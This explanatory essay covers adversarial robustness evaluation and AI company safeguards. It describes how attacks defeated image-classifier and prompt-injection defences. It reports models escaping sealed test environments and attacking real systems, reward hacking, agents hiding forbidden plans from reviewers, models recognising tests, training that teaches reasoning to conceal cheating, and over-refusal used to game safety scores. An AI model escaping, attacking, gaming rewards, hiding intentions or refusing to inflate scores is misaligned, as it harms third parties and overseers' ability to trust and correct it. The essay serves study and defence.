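Researchers who publish defences for image classifiers report how well the defences resist attack. Outside researchers have challenged these AI safety claims several times by testing many of the defences again. Between the 2018 and 2020 re-tests, most authors adopted the kind of test that experts recommended. The results of these re-tests are the closest measured parallel in AI to developers who follow a security rule without getting its protection.

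### Why a defence needs its own attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker might change the colours in a photograph of a deer by amounts too small to notice, and a classifier that had recognised the deer would then label it a frog. Researchers limit the size of the changes. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a common limit is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of each colour value, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

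A model's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the model still gets right. This gives only an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attack they tried

If a model still classifies 60 out of 100 pictures correctly under an attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60%. It could be zero, because a better attack might fool the model on those 60 too, so testing with a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

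Most attacks follow the gradient. The attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the correct answer less likely, changes all the values slightly in those directions, and repeats. If a defence rounds the colours before passing the picture to the model, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the calculation gives zero and the attacker can't tell which way to change the values. But pictures that fool the model may still exist within the limit, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can allow for it. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it targets is called an adaptive attack.

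### The 2018 re-test

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven interfered with the gradient, on purpose or by accident. The researchers got past six of these completely and the seventh partly.

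One defence resized each picture and added a border, both at random. Its developers had considered an attack that accounted for many more of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used an attack of this kind to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Another defence re-encoded each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. In the re-test, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The designers had used the same weak attack to test the defence and to generate the training examples, so the model never learned to resist a stronger one.

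In their own results, adversarial examples made for a different model cut accuracy to 67%, but the attack with full access to the defended model left it at 80%. This was a warning sign. Extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the attack with full access must not have been the strongest one possible.

### A checklist that warns against following it

The following year, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published advice on testing defences, including a long checklist. It tells researchers, among other things, to:

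- state what the attacker wants, knows and can do
- use attacks adapted to the defence
- check that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker can make very large changes
- check that doubling the number of steps doesn't make the attack more successful.

Each item on the list would have exposed the fault in several real evaluations, but the first item is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". Carlini and colleagues called the items "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences did not. They thought following the list blindly would probably do more harm than good. They also expected researchers to start making different mistakes, so they dated the list and planned to keep revising it.

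A completed checklist can give a reader very little information. An appendix added in a later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers many checklist items one by one. The entry on accuracy without an attack reads "We reported." The entry on the threat model mostly lists features the defence doesn't have, such as a detector for adversarial inputs, although that item is about the attacker. The defence may still be sound, and the paper does report testing it with an attack designed for it, but the checklist answers don't show whether it is.

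### The 2020 re-test

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. The researchers chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences. Most of these defences had been published with adaptive tests, but the researchers got past all 13 using only well-known techniques.

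One of the 13 defences combined several models, each answering a different yes-or-no question about the picture. Its paper plotted accuracy against the size of the attacker's changes, as the checklist recommends, and cited the falling curve as "crucial evidence" that the defence was genuinely robust. But accuracy was still nearly 40% when the attacker could change each value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

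A working attack could not produce that result. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so changing each by at most 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same plain grey. The classifier would then have to give them all the same label, which would be right for about one picture in ten. The curve therefore showed that the attack was failing, because a series of calculations in the defence made the gradient unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues removed those calculations and attacked more persistently. At the usual limit of 0.031, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

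A second defence, ME-Net, deleted pixels at random and reconstructed the picture from the rest. Its developers tested it with an attack technique that Athalye's team had developed for defences that block the gradient. The technique dealt with the reconstruction but not the random deletions, which changed at every step of the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 sets of deletions at each step, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 50% to 32%, compared with over 40% for adversarial training alone.

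ME-Net's developers had also designed two adaptive attacks, and both did worse than the borrowed one. They had followed the literal advice to try adaptive attacks, but its purpose was to find the strongest attack on this defence. An adaptive attack that does worse than a general one is a sign that the search isn't finished. The checklist includes a comparison of adaptive and general attacks.

Some tests failed for simpler reasons. The original tests of another defence used many attacks, but several were nearly identical and stopped after ten steps. Making the steps three times as large cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 of them cut it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

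### Whether the authors were following the advice by rote

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that researchers often tested a new defence with an attack that had defeated an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. They suspected that people who had previously re-tested defences encouraged this by publishing only the final, successful attack. They therefore also described their reasoning and some of their failed attempts, and asked readers not to use the new attacks as templates. They point out that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops that attack and little else.

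Rote compliance doesn't explain every case. One team "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defence to survive. They still reduced the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, because the team's original attack was optimised for a slightly wrong target. The team appears to have understood why it needed an adaptive attack but found it hard to design a good one. Researchers testing their own defence also have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for a successful attack after their first attempts fail, since finding one could prevent publication.

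The re-test shows what the defences' authors did, but not whether the cause was misunderstanding, difficulty or lack of motivation. It also doesn't show how many of them had used the 2019 checklist, and some of the papers were written before it existed. The 13 out of 13 result isn't an estimate of the general failure rate, because the researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas. The individual results are more certain, because the defences' authors confirmed them for 12 of the 13 papers.

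### Defences and tests that held up

Adversarial training held up when Athalye and colleagues re-tested published defences in 2018. They could not disprove the claims for its best-known version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That version's developers had already run all the checks for a misleading gradient that Athalye's team later listed, so they seem to have known what could go wrong before the list existed.

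Later defences did better under a standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, and tested the models themselves with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. They found that the reported accuracy of several published defences was much too high. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in 2021, which used a form of adversarial training, was 66.56% accurate under attack and 92.23% accurate without one.

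RobustBench builds some of the experts' understanding into the test, much as a good cryptographic library does for encryption. It excludes three types of defence that tend to stop standard attacks without making the model more robust. It also flags a result as doubtful if an attack that doesn't use the gradient does noticeably better than the ones that do. One model flagged this way had a reported accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and the researchers reduced it further to 7.4% by running the gradient-free attack more times.

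A standard test such as AutoAttack still misses some weaknesses. It only partly defeated two defences that Tramèr and colleagues had defeated completely, and it doesn't work directly on defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Croce and colleagues also warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may make larger changes to inputs.

Researchers can also test the attack itself. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, modify a model slightly so that every picture is guaranteed to have an adversarial example. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to be evidence for a defence. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this check, while stronger attacks that defeated the defences passed it. An author could run the check without knowing what was wrong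 with the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still finds flaws and inconsistencies in how researchers assess attacks, and offers a public ranking of attacks.

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no change within a stated limit can make the model misclassify a given picture. The proof does not cover changes outside that limit. Carlini and colleagues prefer proof where it is possible, but note that it covers only the pictures checked and that the best uncertified defences often appear far more robust. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) also describes an attack on certified defences.

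Adversarial training has drawbacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust models have come closer to the ordinary accuracy of undefended ones, but that a substantial gap remains, especially on harder image datasets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training scales poorly to larger models and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack.

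### Testing defences for language models

The same problem has returned with language models, which developers try to protect against users seeking harmful answers and against instructions hidden in documents. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) re-tested 12 published defences and found that none withstood strong adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed tests still make defences look stronger than they are.

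Evaluation may even have become harder. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that researchers now study problems that are less clearly defined than small changes to a picture, where everyone could agree on how large a change was allowed and what counted as a mistake. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that outside re-tests will become rarer because attacking a language model takes so much time and computing power. Nasr and colleagues show that such re-tests are still possible, but think the results mean little unless the attackers have considerable resources.

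Some researchers now plan for adaptive attacks from the start. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined language-model defences, tests existing defences against an attacker who knows which defence is in place, and identifies the one defence that the researchers lacked the resources to test this way. The developers of those defences had originally tested them against the attacks available at the time.

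## Alignment safeguards as standard procedure at AI companies

AI companies now routinely apply several safeguards to every new model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both published accounts of their own safeguards failing. These accounts show outsiders what each safeguard depended on and how the company discovered the failure. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so it leaves out any failures they didn't notice or publish.

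### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers and automated monitors read it for signs that the model is planning to cheat or deceive. This monitoring works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Developers can undermine that during reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for high-scoring attempts at a task.

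Suppose developers reward a model for passing programming tests, and deduct points whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. With invented numbers, the average scores might be:

| What the model does | Score for the task | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

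Training favours a model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning. The developers would see mentions of cheating disappear and might think they had solved the problem, but the model would still be cheating and they could no longer detect it from the reasoning.

OpenAI has a policy against scoring a model's reasoning directly because, according to its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, its earlier research had shown that models can learn to omit incriminating thoughts. The post also reports that OpenAI accidentally broke this policy. A new automated system found that reasoning had affected the scores in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several "Instant" and "mini" models. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

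Anthropic also accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the mistake to several misconfigurations in its training software. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that the mistake affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It counts this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic.

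Both companies knew the rule and the reason for it, so these were mistakes rather than rote compliance. But they went unnoticed for the same reason as the duplicated line in Apple's code. A training run continues normally whether or not the scoring program has access to the reasoning, so someone has to check for the fault to find it.

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software. An environment is a set of tasks and the program that scores them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and required each one to pass a new review after repair. However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer.

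A developer who follows the rule still doesn't know whether a model's reasoning is informative. OpenAI tries to test this directly by measuring "monitorability", which it defines as how well a monitor can predict relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. After the accidental scoring, OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. OpenAI has since added monitorability results to its published reports on several older models and released some of the tests for other developers. Such tests could reveal damage even if the rule doesn't mention its cause.

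The reason behind the rule applies beyond written reasoning, because a model can learn to produce any sign of good behaviour that earns a reward. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, partly because the model was exploiting a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic later added a program to detect attempts to escape from training environments, and modified the program to avoid teaching models to evade it. A developer who knew only the rule "don't score the reasoning" might not have thought to make that modification.

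### Sealed test environments

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can break into computer systems. They often switch off the safeguards that would block such behaviour in the released version, to measure what the model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach any real systems.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations while trying to complete their exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, knew about it. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

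The tests had still produced scores, so the results did not show that the environment was open. Anthropic began checking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents, the earliest from April, within a day or so. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

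The first search also missed some runs. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. It had found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic says it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Other measures could have helped, but the company had switched off the usual safeguards, told Claude that there was no internet, and mostly reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first two choices made sense only if the environment was sealed, so one false assumption weakened several defences at once, as with Coral's seven hidden keys.

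The false statement in the instructions may have made things worse, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In July Anthropic thought this explained most of what had happened, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It later withdrew that view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's written reasoning.

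Anthropic tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour by restarting the models from points partway through the incidents and changing the evidence available to them. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but hardly changed its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model had stopped of its own accord during the original incident, which Anthropic first found encouraging, but it carried on attacking in most of the repeats.

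Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Such reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. One of Anthropic's newer monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident when the company tested it on the records, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A model's reasoning can mislead developers even if they keep it out of the reward.

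In August Anthropic introduced requirements for outside testers, which it also follows itself. Testers should, among other things:

- check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation
- have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision and without internet access
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models look elsewhere when it doesn't
- tell the model what it must not do, instead of what it supposedly can't do
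- monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

The second item is a negative test of the environment. The fourth is useful because "do not access the internet" is still a clear instruction if the internet turns out to be available, while "you have no internet access" would be false.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company should not rely on isolation alone and now monitors all internal use of models that can operate tools. In September, a model in training reached the internet through another misconfiguration, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

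OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the models broke in. This is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the system. The September alert was for a new event, but a single success doesn't show how often the system would miss such events.

A safeguard can also be missing for a long time where people assume it is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Few ordinary conversations would trigger such a filter, so its absence would be hard to notice from normal use.

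### Tests that models may recognise

Companies also run standard tests of how a model behaves, for example by giving it a chance to deceive someone. The results are less useful if the model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a share r of the tests, and always behaves well in those. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × q

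A model that would misbehave 10% of the time, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, will misbehave in only 1% of tests. A developer who sees this rate fall from one model to the next can't tell from the rate alone whether the new model is less prone to misbehave or better at recognising tests.

This complicated an experiment described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. The rate at which the models deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, both of which are now old models. OpenAI warned that the models might have become better at recognising tests. Under the simple formula, o3's recognition of tests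 would have to rise from zero to about 97% to explain the whole fall, so better recognition probably explains only part of it.

Researchers can check what models write for signs that they recognise a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had a language model rate these signs from 1, for none, to 10, for text that states the model is being tested and gives reasons for that conclusion. Two openly available models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.000 and 1.002 before any further training. The two models therefore almost never mentioned being tested, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. More capable models may also recognise tests more often.

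In the incidents at Anthropic, however, the models said they were in a simulation and behaved worse. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure could overstate the danger if the newer models are more careful with real systems, or understate it if they persuade themselves that real systems are simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

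Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning, partly because of recognition and partly because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one, closing a known gap, but thinks others probably remain.

Developers can check whether a behavioural test can detect a bad model by deliberately making one. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. This shows that the simulations can expose severe misbehaviour, at least in a model that doesn't hide it. Zimmermann's team did a similar check when they planted adversarial examples to see whether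 an attack could find them.

### Automating the search for a fix

The strongest evidence that developers can improve alignment by following a procedure comes from the study by Chen and colleagues, done mostly at Anthropic. They assigned AI agents to correct ten known failures in small language models, one at a time. The failures included deception, flattering agreement with users, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

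Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent used the score to choose what to try next. This continued for up to 48 hours.

The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests of the failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 the method had closed:

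share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the results of the n tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares of the gap closed on each test and takes the nth root. A method that closes 75% of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third has an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one test. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

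According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a further test the agents had never seen. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always reduced the failure in conversations run by Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

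The agents mostly used known techniques. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach based on published work. Their methods also beat the best ideas from human researchers on all seven failures that humans had proposed ideas for. That comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results, so with good measurements and many attempts, they apparently didn't need an expert to suggest a method.

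The agents did need experts to choose the tests. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one test of hidden instructions, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two others, it closed only 2.0% of the gap and made the model worse (−11.9%), respectively. Similarly, three teams that each worked on a single test of harmful requests found methods that improved results on that test but made almost no average difference to the others.

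Agents could also score well on some of these tests by making the model refuse more. The researchers knew that refusing everything is the easiest way to look safe, so they added a check for this in advance. On one test, the methods they rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those they accepted.

Even with several tests, higher scores eventually stopped bringing much benefit outside those tests. Petri rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst, and the untrained model scored 8.7 for hidden instructions. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings reduced this to 2.5, and the top method reduced it to 2.1. For deception, the top method did no better than a middling one. The researchers examined only four methods for each failure, so the pattern is uncertain.

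### Whether the improvement carried over

For the unseen tests, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose new situations in which the failure had the same cause as in the tests the agents worked on. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for instance, may need different remedies, so they didn't expect a method for one to correct the other. The main results therefore show that the improvement carried over to new examples of the targeted behaviour, not that the models became better aligned in general.

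The checks for side effects were also fairly loose. For all ten failures, the selected methods made the model worse at following instructions, and for five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The researchers ran a separate experiment on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B to see whether correcting one failure made another worse. For a week, 12 agents worked on each model, and Petri scored ten kinds of bad behaviour together. On GLM-4-32B, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten. But 135 attempts made the model more willing to help with something harmful, though the change was rarely statistically significant.

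The best accepted method for that model scored 21.6 on a combined scale of 0 to 100. Another method scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, the researchers would have selected a much less helpful model and reported more than twice the improvement.

Chen and colleagues also tried the procedure on a more advanced model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on Petri's tests, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the model's score on those tests, so the similar results don't show that its version was nearly as safe.

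The researchers found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. An agent better at hiding its intentions might have escaped notice.

The procedure worked for failures researchers already knew how to measure. Nobody had a test for the situation in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents until after the incidents happened, so agents like these would have had no score to improve.

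### Frameworks and outside assessments

Governments have started to set rules for how AI companies manage these risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company says its main internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements, so the public document covers only part of what OpenAI does.

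The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight. Less than two months after OpenAI published the framework, the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The framework describes how OpenAI meant to assess risks, but someone has to examine a particular environment to find out whether it is sealed.

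In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements allowing closer outside scrutiny by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can examine models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

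Apollo's assessment resembles a review of a safety case, because it starts from claims that could turn out to be false. As quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four claims are that:

- training did not encourage models to subvert oversight
- demanding tests do not provoke subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

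A written rule against scoring the reasoning can't establish the fourth claim, which requires evidence that the reasoning is still informative.

The assessors' independence has limits. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

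Anthropic's agreement with METR covers the four cybersecurity incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it considers necessary.
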